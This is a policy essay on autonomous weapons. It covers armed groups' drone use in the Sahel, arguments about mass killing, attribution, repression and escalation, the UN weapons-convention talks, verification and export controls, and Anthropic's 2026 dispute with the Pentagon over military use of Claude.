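Analyst Rida Lyammouri said that offline AI tools can help armed groups' drones avoid detection and jamming in the Sahel, the dry region south of the Sahara, according to Dutch Caribbean News' *Are ‘low-cost, high-impact’ drones making Sahel fighters tougher to beat?*. The article names Mistral, a language model that is useful for searching and writing but doesn't by itself steer a drone.

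*AI-Enabled Purple Teaming for Counter-Drone Security in Sahel* (Lyammouri and Milnes, 2026) examines 245 drone incidents in the Sahel and neighbouring countries between September 2023 and July 2026, and shows how much armed groups there depend on human operators. In the most ambitious attack, in March 2026, the Azawad Liberation Front, a rebel group in northern Mali, sent about 25 drones in two waves against a camp at Gao airport. Eighteen pilots operated the drones, although reports called the attack a swarm.

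Lyammouri and Milnes estimate that the attack took about 8,600 hours of training, or nearly 480 hours per pilot, and about 180 practice drones. The pilots also relied on a wider team of roughly 54 people. These numbers come from Ukrainian training data adjusted for conditions in the Sahel, so they are only a rough guide to what the group did. An air-defence system reportedly shot down 12 of the drones, and satellite pictures taken the next day showed no major damage.

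Autonomy would remove only part of this burden. It could save most of the pilots' training, but somebody would still have to find targets, handle explosives, charge batteries and repair the drones. Limited payloads also restrict commercial drones, as Dass (2026) notes in *Persistent Threat of Drone-Enabled Lone Actor Terrorism*, and autonomy wouldn't let small drones carry more.

An older case shows that a group with the right specialist can still struggle to expand production. The Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo had a member with a master's degree in chemistry who made working sarin, a nerve gas, and the cult killed 12 people with it on the Tokyo underground in 1995. But according to O'Neill and colleagues, the gas became less pure when the cult tried to make more of it.

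Lyammouri and Milnes think a shortage of drones now holds back the Sahel's armed groups more than a lack of skill does. Ukraine produced an estimated 2.2 million drones in 2024, but it needed a national industry to do so. JNIM, the jihadist group that carries out the most drone attacks in the region, has shown no new ability for over a year. Shortage also affects which drones a group prefers. JNIM increasingly drops bombs from reusable drones. Self-guided drones that explode on impact would use up the group's stock faster.

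Piloted drones with fibre-optic cables also resist jamming, which is one of the main advantages of autonomy. By June 2024, Hezbollah was flying first-person-view drones, which a pilot steers through an onboard camera, but the Institute for the Study of War's *Hezbollah's Pivot to FPV Drones Requires Israeli Overmatch* reports that the group didn't yet use them on a meaningful scale. By May 2026, they had become central to its campaign. *How Hezbollah's $300 drones are challenging Israeli military* (Christou and Borger, 2026) describes one with a cable that killed an Israeli soldier and injured six others.

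### Defences spread as well

The first group to adopt a weapon may soon lose its advantage. Resistance groups in Myanmar used cheap drones to capture territory after the 2021 coup, while the army relied mainly on ageing aircraft. According to ACLED's *The War From the Sky*, the army then built its own drone force, learned from its opponents, jammed their drones and disrupted their supplies. DW's *Myanmar's armed rebel groups lose edge in drone warfare* (2025) reported that the groups were losing their lead by July 2025.

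Jamming also gives attackers a reason to adopt autonomy. O'Neill and colleagues point out that defenders have to destroy an autonomous drone physically, which often costs more than the drone did. In simulated attacks by Lyammouri and Milnes, a site with a good mix of defences stopped about 90% of ordinary drones but only 51% of those with fibre-optic cables, which give off no radio signal. An autonomous drone that keeps its radio off would probably share that advantage.

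Most armed groups in the Sahel don't yet need autonomous drones. Defenders used counter-drone equipment in only ten of the 245 incidents, about 4%. A group whose ordinary drones already get through gains little from autonomous ones, though this could change as governments buy jammers.

### When autonomy would make a difference

Russell expects small numbers of home-made autonomous weapons to be not much more dangerous than small numbers of piloted ones, apart from making remote assassination easier. The real threat, in Russell's view, comes from large numbers, because a small group can find only so many pilots. If each pilot flies one drone at a time, a group with P pilots and D drones can attack with at most

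min(P, D)

drones at once. With autonomous drones, the limit is simply D. The Azawad Liberation Front had 18 pilots and about 25 drones at Gao, so autonomy would have let it launch 25 at once instead of 18, a gain of 39%. With 1,000 drones and the same pilots, it could have launched about 55 times as many.

Autonomy matters most to a group that has far more drones than pilots, and few armed groups have that many. Islamic State reputedly attacked Iraqi forces with about 70 armed drones almost simultaneously in December 2016, but armed groups in the Sahel still use drones on a far smaller scale than in Ukraine. Lyammouri and Milnes note that these groups would need a factory or a sponsor to reach that scale. Some groups elsewhere have sponsors, and Global ECCO's *Rogues with Robots* describes Iran as an especially generous supplier of uncrewed weapons to Hezbollah, Hamas and the Houthis. Groups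 can also help each other. ADF Magazine reports that two Somali jihadist groups are working with the Houthis to develop their drones.

The lack of confirmed cases so far is weak evidence about the next few years. The Combating Terrorism Center's *On the Horizon* finds that terrorists' use of drones tends to stay stable and then change in rapid bursts. Fishman expects terrorists to carry out simple autonomous or semi-autonomous attacks within a few years, noting that al-Qaeda still ignored social media in 2007 but was adopting it in earnest three years later. An individual or small group could attempt such an attack with a few converted drones. Thousands of drones would more likely come from a government that already makes them and decides to arm an ally.

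## How autonomous weapons could be misused

A government with thousands of autonomous drones, or an ally it arms, can misuse them even if no one has tampered with them. Critics fear that with such weapons a few people could kill thousands, killers could escape detection, rulers could crush protests without relying on soldiers, and leaders would go to war more readily.

Kempkey, Boddy and Ge-Wang (2026), in *Non-Great-Power Conflict and AI Risk*, calculate the expected harm from terrorism as

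expected harm = attempts × success rate × severity

Autonomous weapons could make attacks more severe by letting a small group launch more weapons at once. They could also lead to more attempted attacks by making attackers harder to catch.

### Mass killing by a few people

Autonomous drones don't each need a pilot, so ten people could launch as many as they can obtain and prepare. In an article, Stuart Russell and three co-authors therefore call autonomous weapons potential weapons of mass destruction. The blog post *The Perils Of Loitering Ord(i)nances* (2018) reproduces much of the article.

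Suppose ten people launch 1,000 drones, defences stop 90% of them, and 30% of the rest carry out an effective strike:

1,000 × 0.1 × 0.3 = 30 strikes

With one pilot per drone, the group would average only 10 × 0.1 × 0.3 = 0.3 strikes. These numbers are invented, but changing them one or two at a time shows which ones affect the result most.

| Assumptions | Expected strikes |
|---|---|
| 1,000 drones, 90% stopped, 30% of the rest effective | 30 |
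| The same, but every drone that gets through is effective | 100 |
| The same as the first row, but defences stop 51% | 147 |
| The same as the first row, but defences stop 99% | 3 |
| 25 drones, 90% stopped, 30% of the rest effective | 0.75 |
| 25 drones and no defences, 30% effective | 7.5 |

The number of drones matters most when the attacker is an armed group. The rebels who attacked Gao airport in Mali had about 25. With that many, a group would average fewer than eight strikes even against an undefended target. With 1,000, it would average 30 against good defences. If the attacker is a government that already has thousands of drones, the target's defences matter most, because raising the share of drones they stop from 90% to 99% prevents nine in ten of the strikes that would otherwise get through.

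Autonomy also doesn't remove the work of preparing the drones. If each one takes an hour, ten people would need 100 hours each to prepare 1,000 drones, and somewhere to store them. The calculation also gives only an average, and a weakness shared by all the drones could make the whole attack fail.

Coordinating large numbers of drones is a smaller obstacle. The Modern War Institute notes that the chip company Intel flew 100 drones together in 2016 and 2,018 in 2018. But those flights faced no defences, and the institute adds that the harm a swarm could do depends heavily on the defences it meets.

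### The dispute over *Slaughterbots*

In November 2017 Russell and the Future of Life Institute released *Slaughterbots*, a short film in which palm-sized drones use facial recognition to kill politicians and student activists. Paul Scharre, who had led the working group that drafted the Pentagon's policy on autonomous weapons, published a critique of the film the next month.

Scharre agreed that the technology existed, but he thought the film made four assumptions that ranged from "questionable" to "completely fanciful", according to Mind Matters' *Slaughterbots* (2018). The film assumed that governments would mass-produce tiny drones as weapons of mass destruction, that no effective defence existed, that governments couldn't keep military-grade weapons from terrorists, and that terrorists could launch large coordinated attacks.

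On supply, Russell and his co-authors replied that the Switchblade, a small American munition designed to kill people, was already in mass production. They expected an arms race to make such weapons smaller and cheaper, perhaps cheaper than an AK-47. They estimated that Islamic State's 2015 budget of about $2 billion could have bought millions if a black market had offered them. Ukraine has since made millions of drones, which supports their argument about production. But those drones were mostly designed for soldiers to pilot, and Scharre had doubted only that governments would build drones for mass killing.

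Scharre pointed out that militaries were already working on ways to jam, shoot down or trap small drones, and that chicken wire could stop the ones in the film. Russell's group replied that in the Blitz, the German bombing of Britain in the Second World War, British countermeasures were at most 1.5% effective after nine months and 40,000 bomber sorties. This example shows that defences can lag for months even when a country badly needs them, but not that they always will.

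The war in Ukraine gives some support to both sides. Choussat (2026), a researcher at the Center for AI Safety, writes that 75% of some types of drone never reach their targets, yet drones cause 80% of the casualties. Choussat argues that civilians would be harder to protect than soldiers. Jamming doesn't stop a drone that makes its own decisions, and no city can put nets and interceptors everywhere. But Scharre noted that terrorists already kill civilians by driving cars into crowds, which takes far less preparation.

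The two sides disagree least about whether states can control these weapons. Scharre accepted that nobody could keep crude home-made weapons from terrorists. Russell told Breaking Defense (*Genocide Swarms & Assassin Drones*, 2019) that no spy agency could stop everyone who builds a few drones, and that the real barrier was mass production. They still disagree about whether mass-produced weapons would leak out of state control. A World Economic Forum article (2022) notes that Turkish-made Kargu drones reached forces in Libya despite an arms embargo, so governments can't always keep such weapons under control. However, no armed group is known to have obtained thousands of autonomous drones.

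Scharre (2018), in *Debating Slaughterbots and the Future of Autonomous Weapons*, predicted that armed groups would carry out more drone attacks, on a larger scale and with more autonomy, but thought these were unlikely to amount to mass destruction. His examples included an attack with 13 home-made drones on a Russian air base in Syria. Attacks have become more common. Kempkey and colleagues report that Mexican cartels carried out 5 drone attacks in 2020, 233 in 2022 and 260 in the first half of 2023. Individual attacks haven't clearly grown larger. Islamic State reputedly used about 70 drones at once in 2016, and the rebels at Gao used about 25 in 2026.

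So far the evidence fits Scharre's forecast better than the film. It is less informative about what would happen if a government gave an ally thousands of finished autonomous weapons. In an article excerpted by his think tank, CNAS (2018), Scharre wrote that the dispute was as much about politics and how institutions react as about engineering.

### Killing without a traceable attacker

Fear of arrest or retaliation deters some would-be killers. More people might take the risk if a drone could find its victim long after its owner had left, without a radio link that investigators could trace. AI can also help an attacker work out where somebody lives. Someone has already tried to kill Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro, with two exploding drones. Russell told Harter and Whittell that swarms of autonomous weapons would be "cheap, effective, unattributable and easily proliferated" once major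 powers mass-produced them.

"Unattributable" is too strong, because a drone attack can leave several kinds of evidence.

| Evidence | What it can reveal | What it may leave open |
|---|---|---|
| Wreckage | The drone's make and parts | Who launched it |
| Supply records | Who bought the parts | Whether the buyer passed them on |
| Software | The route, the kinds of target and perhaps the author | Who ordered the attack |

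After the Zaporizhzhia attack, investigators had the drone's parts and, according to Ukrainian officials, targeting code they could read. Encryption would have hidden the code, and the supply trail could have ended at a reseller. Investigators also had an obvious suspect because Russia was already attacking the city. After an assassination in peacetime, the same evidence might identify only a product that thousands of people had bought.

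Each attack gives investigators another chance to find a trail that identifies the attacker, and they need only one. Suppose that in each attack, wreckage, supply records and software each have an independent 10% chance of identifying the attacker. The chance that at least one does so is 1 − 0.9³ ≈ 27% after one attack and 1 − 0.9¹⁵ ≈ 79% after five. A single killing could well go unsolved, but an attacker would find it much harder to remain unidentified through a long campaign. Reusing the same parts or code would also help investigators connect the attacks.

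The anonymity autonomous weapons offer would help some attackers more than others. Terrorist groups often claim responsibility for attacks because they want publicity, while a government may only need enough doubt to avoid retaliation. It can deny an attack despite evidence of its involvement, as long as other governments disagree about the proof. Autonomous weapons would add to an existing problem, since hired killers and bombs on timers already offer some anonymity.

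### Repression and coups

A ruler who orders troops to fire on a crowd depends on them to obey. In August 1991, Soviet special forces declined to storm the Russian parliament, and the coup against Mikhail Gorbachev collapsed within days. Autonomous drones have no conscience and no relatives in the crowd, so a ruler who replaced troops with them could order a massacre without risking a mutiny.

Simmons-Edler and colleagues warn that replacing soldiers with autonomous weapons threatens representative government unless there are safeguards against tyrannical use or sabotage. Piloted drones already attract leaders who distrust their armies because they give a leader more centralised control over force, according to the political scientist Matthew Fuhrmann, quoted in CISAC's *Drones unlikely to change balance of power between countries, scholar finds*. He added that many of the governments seeking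 armed drones were dictatorships. These governments may want the drones for foreign wars, though, and the pilots can still refuse an order.

People would still have to load, launch, repair and update autonomous weapons, and supply the names or descriptions of targets. Any of these people could refuse, leak the plan or disable the weapons. A ruler also needs people to arrest opponents, guard prisons and hold government buildings, which small attack drones can't do.

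But far fewer people could have to cooperate. Suppose a ruler could control a capital with either 10,000 soldiers or a drone force run by 300 technicians. The ruler can choose the 300 for their loyalty, pay them well and keep them away from the protesters. A technician who charges batteries may never see a victim or know what the next mission is, and so may be less likely to refuse than a soldier facing a crowd. The need for staff therefore only weakens the argument.

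The same concentration of control also endangers the ruler. Mutinous officers normally have to persuade many units to join a coup, but a few people with access to the drones' commands or software updates might be able to take over the whole force or switch it off. Requiring several officials from separate institutions to approve a domestic deployment would make a massacre or a coup harder, provided the ruler couldn't replace all of them.

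### Easier wars and arms races

Simmons-Edler and colleagues argue that autonomous weapons would make war more likely even if they harmed no more civilians than human soldiers do. Leaders who start a war risk a backlash when their own soldiers die. If machines do the fighting, fewer of those soldiers die and leaders risk less backlash, so they may attack when they would otherwise have held back. More capable autonomous weapons would make the problem worse, because they could replace more soldiers.

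Simmons-Edler and colleagues expect a strong country with autonomous weapons to face less opposition at home when it attacks a weak one. The weaker side, unable to inflict casualties on the battlefield, may turn to terrorism or assassination instead. They expect equally strong countries to have more small clashes, any of which could grow into a larger war. The public would also find it harder to learn about war crimes, because there would be fewer soldiers and journalists on the battlefield.

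Fewer deaths in each war don't necessarily mean fewer deaths overall:

total deaths = number of wars × average deaths per war

If autonomous weapons halved the deaths in each war but tripled the number of wars, total deaths would rise by 50%. Scharre tells a similar story about the Gatling gun, an early machine gun. Its inventor hoped it would save lives by letting armies fight with fewer soldiers, but it made war much deadlier.

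Supporters of deterrence argue that weapons that spare a country's own soldiers can help prevent war. A threat works only if the other side believes it, and a country's threats are more believable if it can keep fighting without losing soldiers. The political scientist Amy Zegart makes this case for armed drones in Stanford FSI's *Armed drones changing conflict faster than anticipated, Stanford scholar finds*. An opponent who expects a long fight may give way before it starts. Belfer Center's *Code, Command, and Conflict* agrees that autonomous weapons can make threats more credible without a large mobilisation, but warns that they also create new chances of unintended escalation. They would make an aggressor's threats more credible too. Zegart sees the clearest advantage where only one country has armed drones, and that advantage could help the country coerce its neighbour as easily as prevent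 a war.

Evidence from drones supports part of the argument that autonomous weapons make war easier. In October 2015 Turkey shot down a Russian drone, and Russia publicly ignored it. A month later Turkey shot down a crewed Russian jet, and Russia responded with air strikes on Turkish-backed rebels in Syria. *Wargame of Drones* (Lin-Greenberg, 2022) tested whether the presence of a crew explains such differences. Seven small teams of people with military experience had 30 minutes to plan a response after a fictional country shot down an American reconnaissance aircraft. The scenario varied between teams only in whether the aircraft had a crew.

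| What the team lost | Teams | Teams that recommended military strikes |
|---|---|---|
| An unarmed drone | 4 | 0 |
| A crewed aircraft, with four people killed | 3 | 3 |

If aircraft type had made no difference and three teams would have chosen strikes anyway, the chance of exactly this split would have been 1 in 35. The sample was tiny, but a survey experiment with military officers supported the result. One participant who had lost a drone said, "We are not going to war over a Predator."

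*How drones are altering contemporary warfare* (Dizikes, 2025) describes a later book by Lin-Greenberg, which finds that drones have made leaders willing to use force in more situations, but that these confrontations often don't escalate. This supports the claim that leaders use force more often when it is easier to use, and counts against the claim that the resulting clashes usually grow into wars.

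Al Majalla's *Drones Are Destabilizing Global Politics* argues that drones make conflict tempting and cheap, and points to their large role in Libya, Nagorno-Karabakh, Syria and Ukraine. But their role in these wars doesn't show that leaders would have kept the peace without drones.

For autonomous weapons, a more important limit of the research on restraint is that it mostly concerns countries that lost a machine. The absence of a pilot may do nothing to calm a country whose people die in a drone attack. That country may also struggle to tell whether the attack was deliberate. UNIDIR (2023), the UN's disarmament research institute, warns that governments have been so secretive about armed drones that the two sides in a crisis may interpret their use differently. An attack caused by a software error would be even harder to interpret.

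People also disagree about whether countries are already in an arms race. In an interview with Luisa Rodriguez, Scharre rejected the label, noting that AI accounts for only about 1% of the US defence budget. He sees countries competing over who can adopt the technology best. But the Belfer Center cites estimates that global military spending on AI doubled from $4.6 billion in 2022 to $9.2 billion in 2023 and would reach $38.8 billion by 2028, an average rise of about 33% a year after 2023. Competition to adopt weapons can also be dangerous at any level of spending if it leads armies to cut their testing short.

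### The case for machines that follow the laws of war

Ronald Arkin, a roboticist at Georgia Tech, thinks the debate pays too little attention to how badly people behave in war. In *The Case for Ethical Autonomy in Unmanned Systems*, Arkin argues that machines could eventually act more ethically on the battlefield than human soldiers. Because he compares machines with soldiers, the objection that machines will make mistakes isn't enough to refute him. If they made fewer mistakes than soldiers do, more civilians would survive. Arkin has called the current level of civilian casualties "utterly and wholly unacceptable" and thinks scientists have a duty to reduce it.

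The main reason to expect an improvement over human soldiers is that a robot doesn't need to protect itself. When a car approaches a checkpoint without slowing down, the driver may be a bomber or a frightened parent who hasn't seen the sign. A soldier who waits to find out may die. A robot can let the car come closer, because its owner loses only a machine if the car explodes. It also won't shoot out of panic or take revenge for a dead friend.

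If Arkin is right, a ban could lead to more civilian deaths. Autonomous weapons could even reduce repression, because a weapon that reliably blocked unlawful orders might protect a crowd better than soldiers who obey them. But a government would have to install such limits and leave them in place. Three of the four misuse arguments concern people who want to break the law, and someone who can change the software can remove the limits.

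Following the law may not be enough either. In Stanford News' *In Drell Lecture, speaker calls for ethics and humanity*, Scharre recalls a little girl whom his team could lawfully have shot as an enemy combatant. The soldiers never considered it, but he thinks a robot programmed to follow the laws of war would have fired. Engineers could add a rule against shooting children, but they would still have to foresee other cases in which a lawful attack would be plainly wrong, and teach the machine to recognise them.

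In *Robots and respect*, the philosopher Robert Sparrow (2016) sees an ethical case for autonomous targeting, at least in specific settings. The case is easiest to make where few civilians are present and targets are distinctive, as with a ship's gun that shoots down missiles. Arkin hopes autonomous weapons will reduce civilian deaths, but that reduction matters most in towns and at checkpoints, where targeting is hardest for machines.

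Armies could test whether autonomous weapons would make fewer wrongful attacks than trained soldiers by putting both through the same realistic situations, including people who surrender, civilians who behave oddly and enemies who use disguises. Independent judges would count missed lawful targets as well as wrongful attacks, since a machine that never fired would make no wrongful attacks. If soldiers wrongly fired in 1% of encounters, a machine would need about 300 trials without a wrongful attack to show with 95% confidence that its rate was lower, and about 3,000 to show that it was below 0.1%. The trials would have to vary, because a machine that handled one scene correctly 3,000 times might still fail in an unfamiliar one.

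Evidence from real operations would have to include the number of attacks as well as the error rate. If a machine made half as many mistakes per attack but its owner launched four times as many attacks, total mistakes would double. The Belfer Center describes systems designed to detect civilians and pause an attack, but a design goal is much weaker evidence than a measured fall in civilian deaths.

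## What treaties, export controls and company rules can do

Thousands of autonomous drones would most likely come from a government's factories, so the most ambitious proposals try to bind governments by treaty. Export controls and company rules work through suppliers instead. Each of these controls needs someone who can detect violations, and achieves little if it doesn't cover the main makers and users of the weapons.

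### What the Geneva conference decided

The UN talks take place under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a 1980 treaty that restricts particular weapons through separate protocols. In 1995 its members banned lasers designed to blind people, before any army had used them widely. The members have passed no new law regulating weapons in the past 30 years, according to a Guardian report summarised in Bot Mutiny's *UN Talks on Autonomous Weapons Treaty Collapse in Geneva After Russian Objections* (2026). The convention's 128 parties act by consensus, so any one of them can block a decision.

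The conference that ended on 21 November 2026 asked its expert group to "elaborate" an instrument on autonomous weapons in 2027 and 2028. JURIST's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026) reports that states will wait until the text is drafted to decide whether it becomes a binding protocol or a non-binding framework. Opponents of binding rules can therefore object first to the draft and later to giving it legal force.

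*Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (Løvold, 2026) traces how the proposal shrank. Choosing the word "elaborate" took most of a night.

| Time | What the proposal asked states to do |
|---|---|
| Early in the week | Negotiate a legally binding protocol by 2028 |
| Friday afternoon | Negotiate a "framework protocol", mainly to specify and codify existing law |
| Friday night | Agree on an instrument with binding and non-binding elements |
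| About 2:00 on Saturday | Negotiate an instrument that includes prohibitions and restrictions |
| By 3:30 | Elaborate an instrument, with no mention of prohibitions or restrictions |

Løvold works for Lex International, which campaigns for a treaty, and some of the account comes from conversations in the corridors. ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026) confirms the final wording and the two-year term.

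Russia holds that existing law already covers these weapons. At a preparatory meeting in September, its delegate said there was no convincing argument for new restrictions and that autonomous weapons could reduce the harm done in war, according to a United Nations transcript. The United States preferred voluntary norms. Israel also opposes binding rules, according to The Straits Times' *Thorny UN talks on regulating 'killer robots' drag past deadline* (2026).

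Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama proposed negotiating a binding protocol on autonomous weapons. The campaign group Stop Killer Robots counted 98 states that supported a binding instrument or were open to one. These states argue that the drafters of the laws of war didn't have automated targeting in mind. Existing law forbids an attack on a surrendering soldier, whether a person or a machine carries it out. But it doesn't specify how much testing a weapon needs or how long it may search for targets on its own, so two armies with very different practices can both claim to comply.

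China's position is harder to classify. Its Ministry of Foreign Affairs supports negotiating a binding instrument "when the conditions are mature", after states have agreed on what it should cover. In a 2022 working paper, China described unacceptable autonomous weapons as ones that, among other things, nobody can stop once they have started. A weapon with a working off switch would fall outside that description, so China could support a ban based on it without giving up much.

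The expert group has a text to build on, a report it adopted on 4 September after 30 days of formal meetings over three years. The report includes a description of autonomous weapons and a requirement for human judgement and control. Austria complained that a few delegations had forced large last-minute changes. Turkey was ready to accept the report on the understanding that it created no new legal obligations, according to another United Nations transcript. Campaigners quoted in World Radio Switzerland's *New global accord close to being finalised* objected that the report doesn't deal with weapons designed to strike people.

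The talks have so far produced no new binding rules. The Swiss president of the conference called the November decision a "significant step forward", and it may become one.

Supporters of a treaty on autonomous weapons could negotiate it in a separate forum, as other governments did when they banned anti-personnel mines in 1997 and cluster munitions in 2008. Those treaties did not need Russian or American consent, and Russia, the United States and China have not joined them. A separate treaty could be strict and quick to write, but it would probably not cover the armies with the most advanced autonomous weapons.

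### Military AI summits

Governments have also tried voluntary declarations. At a summit on responsible military AI in A Coruña, Spain, in February 2026, 35 of the 85 countries present endorsed principles that included human responsibility for AI weapons, clear chains of command and thorough testing. The United States and China did not sign.

Around 60 countries, including the United States and China, endorsed a more general statement at the first of these summits, in The Hague in 2023. At the Seoul summit in 2024, the United States signed and China didn't. The declarations aren't legally binding, so fear of legal obligations can't fully explain why support has fallen. Some governments apparently don't want to make even a political commitment that others could hold against them.

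### Why an inspector can't see autonomy

Suppose a treaty bans drones that choose their own targets but allows piloted ones. An inspector visits a base with 10,000 drones and has to find out whether any break the rule.

A legal drone and an illegal one can have the same frame, camera, radio and computer, so looking at them won't show which is which. The legal drone's software finds a possible target, sends a picture to an operator and waits for approval. Changing one setting in one file could be enough to make it act without waiting, which would make the drone illegal.

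An inspector could ask to read a drone's software. The army might hand over an innocent program and use a different one on the drone, so the inspector would also have to check what is installed. One way is to compare digital fingerprints. A fingerprint is a short string of characters calculated from a file, and it changes if anyone alters the file. If the installed software has the same fingerprint as the approved copy, the two are almost certainly identical.

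Checking a sample of the drones would not be enough, because the army can install legal software before the visit and change it back the next day. Satellite images, which inspectors can use to count missile silos, don't show software updates. Sampling would work if the army left the drones unchanged for the inspection. If it had illegally altered 100 of the 10,000, an inspector who examined 300 at random would have about a 95% chance of finding at least one, since 1 − 0.99^300 ≈ 0.95.

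States also have a reason to refuse such inspections, because a foreign inspector who reads a weapon's software could learn how to deceive it.

A broader ban would be easier to check but would cover far more weapons. The UN description depends on what a weapon can do, so an inspector wouldn't have to prove that anyone had used the autonomous mode. But almost any drone with a camera and a decent computer could gain that mode through an update. A treaty that banned every drone with the necessary hardware would also ban many piloted drones and hobby aircraft.

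States can still make a treaty without inspections. The 1972 ban on biological weapons has none, and the Soviet Union secretly violated it through its Biopreparat programme. An unverified treaty can influence governments that want to obey the law, but other members can't safely assume that a hostile government has complied.

### Records of each strike

Inspectors who can't check a weapon in advance might check how an army used it. In 2013 the physicists Mark Gubrud and Jürgen Altmann proposed that armies keep a record of each attack, including what the operator saw and ordered. Each army would keep its records secret but deposit a digital fingerprint of each one with an international body. If someone later accused an army of an unlawful strike, it could release the record of that strike, and inspectors could recalculate the fingerprint to confirm that nobody had changed the record since the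 deposit.

The fingerprint proves only that the record is old, not that it was true when the army made it. A program could press the "approve" button and record it as a human decision. An army could also leave out a strike, though wreckage or a victim's video might expose the omission.

Honest records would still be useful because they would show how much attention people gave each strike. If one operator approved 1,000 strikes in an eight-hour shift, the average would be about 29 seconds each, too little for a careful review of an unfamiliar target. Jamming makes records harder to collect, since a drone that has lost its link and explodes on impact can't send its last pictures. The army could at least record the orders it gave before launch.

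The ICRC wants to keep the traceability requirement that appeared in the UN draft of July 2026, along with requirements that weapons be predictable and reliable. Traceability helps investigators only if they can get the records, and an army that refuses to release them may be hiding a crime or protecting a military secret.

### Limits on targets, area and time

Other proposals aim to limit the harm autonomous weapons can do by restricting where, when and against what they may operate. In a position paper, the ICRC (2026) calls for limits on the types of target and on the duration, scale and area of an operation. Armies could use these weapons only where no civilians or civilian objects are present, and people would have to be able to intervene and switch them off in time.

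A simple calculation shows why area matters. If a weapon searches for military lorries among similar civilian ones, then

expected mistakes = area × civilian lorries per square kilometre × share misidentified

If an area has four civilian lorries per square kilometre and a weapon mistakes 1% of them for targets, the expected number of mistakes is one in a search of 25 square kilometres and 0.04 in a search of one square kilometre. A cap of two attacks would also limit the damage if the error rate were much higher than the tests suggested, for instance because an enemy had learned to deceive the weapon.

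These limits are hard to apply in a front-line town, where civilians may still live. An army could also remove the limits as easily as it installed them. To tell whether a weapon had struck outside its limits, investigators would need a record of the permitted area and time, deposited by the army before launch, to compare with the place and time of the strike.

The ICRC proposes banning autonomous weapons that target people, partly because it finds it hard to imagine realistic combat in which they wouldn't pose a significant risk of unlawful attacks, including on soldiers who are wounded or trying to surrender. It thinks police might also use them, although human rights law allows lethal force only as a last resort. It also worries that criminals and terrorists would get them.

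Investigators could sometimes enforce this ban by examining wreckage. A model that has learned to recognise people, connected to code that starts an attack, would be strong evidence of a violation, while one trained only on tanks would be evidence of compliance. The ban would have a gap if an army could program its drones to attack motorcycles, knowing that each has a rider. The ICRC's other proposed rule, which allows only targets that are military by nature, would close much of that gap, since motorcycles aren't inherently military. Earlier UN drafts included this restriction, but the July draft did not.

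### The case for technically informed regulation

These tests suggest that a rule's wording has to take account of how the weapons work. Simmons-Edler, Lushenko and colleagues made this argument in a 2025 paper on military AI. They think general principles can't deal with weapons that become unreliable in unfamiliar surroundings, escalate a conflict unexpectedly or gradually weaken human oversight. They want AI researchers involved from the drafting of rules through to their enforcement. They also want a definition that uses a system's behavior to distinguish weapons with modern AI from older autonomous ones.

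The distinction would let regulators require different tests for different weapons. A missile-defence gun with simple rules might need a test of its radar and off switch. A drone with a learned image model might need tests in every type of terrain where the army plans to use it, trials against people trying to deceive it, and new tests after each update.

The last requirement shows what technical advice can add. A rule that only requires a weapon to be reliable lets an army cite a test from three years and 40 software updates ago. Linking each approval to the fingerprint of a particular software version would reveal that the test was out of date. But frequent tests are expensive, and an army at war may need to update its drones within days when the enemy changes its camouflage. Regulators could allow small updates after a short standard test and require a full one when the weapon gets a new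 type of target.

Engineers can measure how often a drone mistakes a bus for a tank, but the error rate to accept is a political question that governments have to decide. Better wording also can't persuade Russia or the United States to accept a rule they don't want.

### Export controls on chips and drone parts

Export controls require sellers to get a licence before they send certain goods to certain places. To enforce them, officials have to know what is in a shipment and who will end up using it.

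The American controls on AI chips mainly target large data-centre chips. The rule of October 2023 scores a chip by multiplying the trillions of operations it can perform each second by the number of bits in each operation, and sets its main threshold at 4,800. An Nvidia H100, a chip for training and running large models, performs about 2,000 trillion 8-bit operations a second:

2,000 × 8 = 16,000

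A small computer from Nvidia's Jetson Orin line performs about 30 trillion:

30 × 8 = 240

The Jetson scores a twentieth of the threshold, yet it can run a model that recognises vehicles. A threshold low enough to cover it would also cover many phones, laptops and games consoles. Chip controls can therefore slow a country that wants to train its own leading language models, but they hardly affect its ability to put a small vision model on a drone.

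Controls based on the buyer's country can cover much weaker electronics. The United States and its allies ban such sales to Russia, but the Zaporizhzhia drone still had a Jetson on board. A distributor may honestly check its customer, a robotics shop, before selling it a box of modules. The shop may then sell them to a trader in another country, who sends them on to Russia. The Moscow purchasing manager who used Claude to write emails that hid the final customer exploited the same weakness.

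If smugglers charge double for a $300 module, modules for 1,000 drones cost $600,000 instead of $300,000. A state at war will hardly notice the difference, but an armed group whose whole drone costs $300 might. These controls could therefore do more against poor buyers than against the governments they usually target.

Rules for complete drones have a similar gap. The Missile Technology Control Regime, an agreement among 35 governments, applies its strictest limits only to missiles and drones that can carry at least 500 kilograms for at least 300 kilometres. Small attack drones fall far below those thresholds. China has required licences for some drones and parts since 2023, and because its companies dominate the market, it has more power over supply than Western governments do. But its officials also have to work out whether an order comes from a farmer or an army.

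### Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon

An AI company can set conditions on how its products are used without waiting for a treaty. Anthropic had supplied Claude to the US Department of Defense, including for classified work, under a contract worth up to $200 million. In early 2026 the department demanded the right to use Claude for all lawful purposes. Anthropic insisted on exceptions for mass surveillance of Americans and for fully autonomous weapons.

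Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said autonomous weapons might prove critical for national defence, but he objected that current models aren't reliable enough to select and attack targets without a person, and would put soldiers and civilians at risk. He also argued that surveillance law had not kept up with AI. The government can buy records of people's movements and web browsing without a warrant, and AI could combine them into a detailed picture of almost anyone's life.

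The Pentagon said it had no wish to do either thing. It objected to a private company deciding which lawful operations the armed forces could carry out, since officers can't stop during a crisis to negotiate with a supplier. Unlike Anthropic, elected governments answer to voters and courts. The weak point in this argument is the word "lawful", because the American directive on autonomous weapons is a department policy that the department can rewrite. A contract that allows every lawful use may therefore come to allow more over time without anyone changing its terms.

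Before its deadline at the end of February, the department threatened to label Anthropic a risk to the military supply chain and to invoke a law that could compel the company to supply Claude. Amodei pointed out that the threats contradicted each other, because one implied that Claude was dangerous and the other that it was essential. Anthropic still refused. President Trump then ordered federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products, and the department applied the supply-chain label, which the government normally reserves for companies linked to foreign adversaries.

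Anthropic sued, and in March a federal judge in California temporarily blocked the measures, finding that they were probably unlawful retaliation. In April an appeals court in Washington declined to suspend a supply-chain designation the department had made under a separate law. Under the two rulings, Anthropic was excluded from Pentagon contracts but could work with other agencies while the cases continued.

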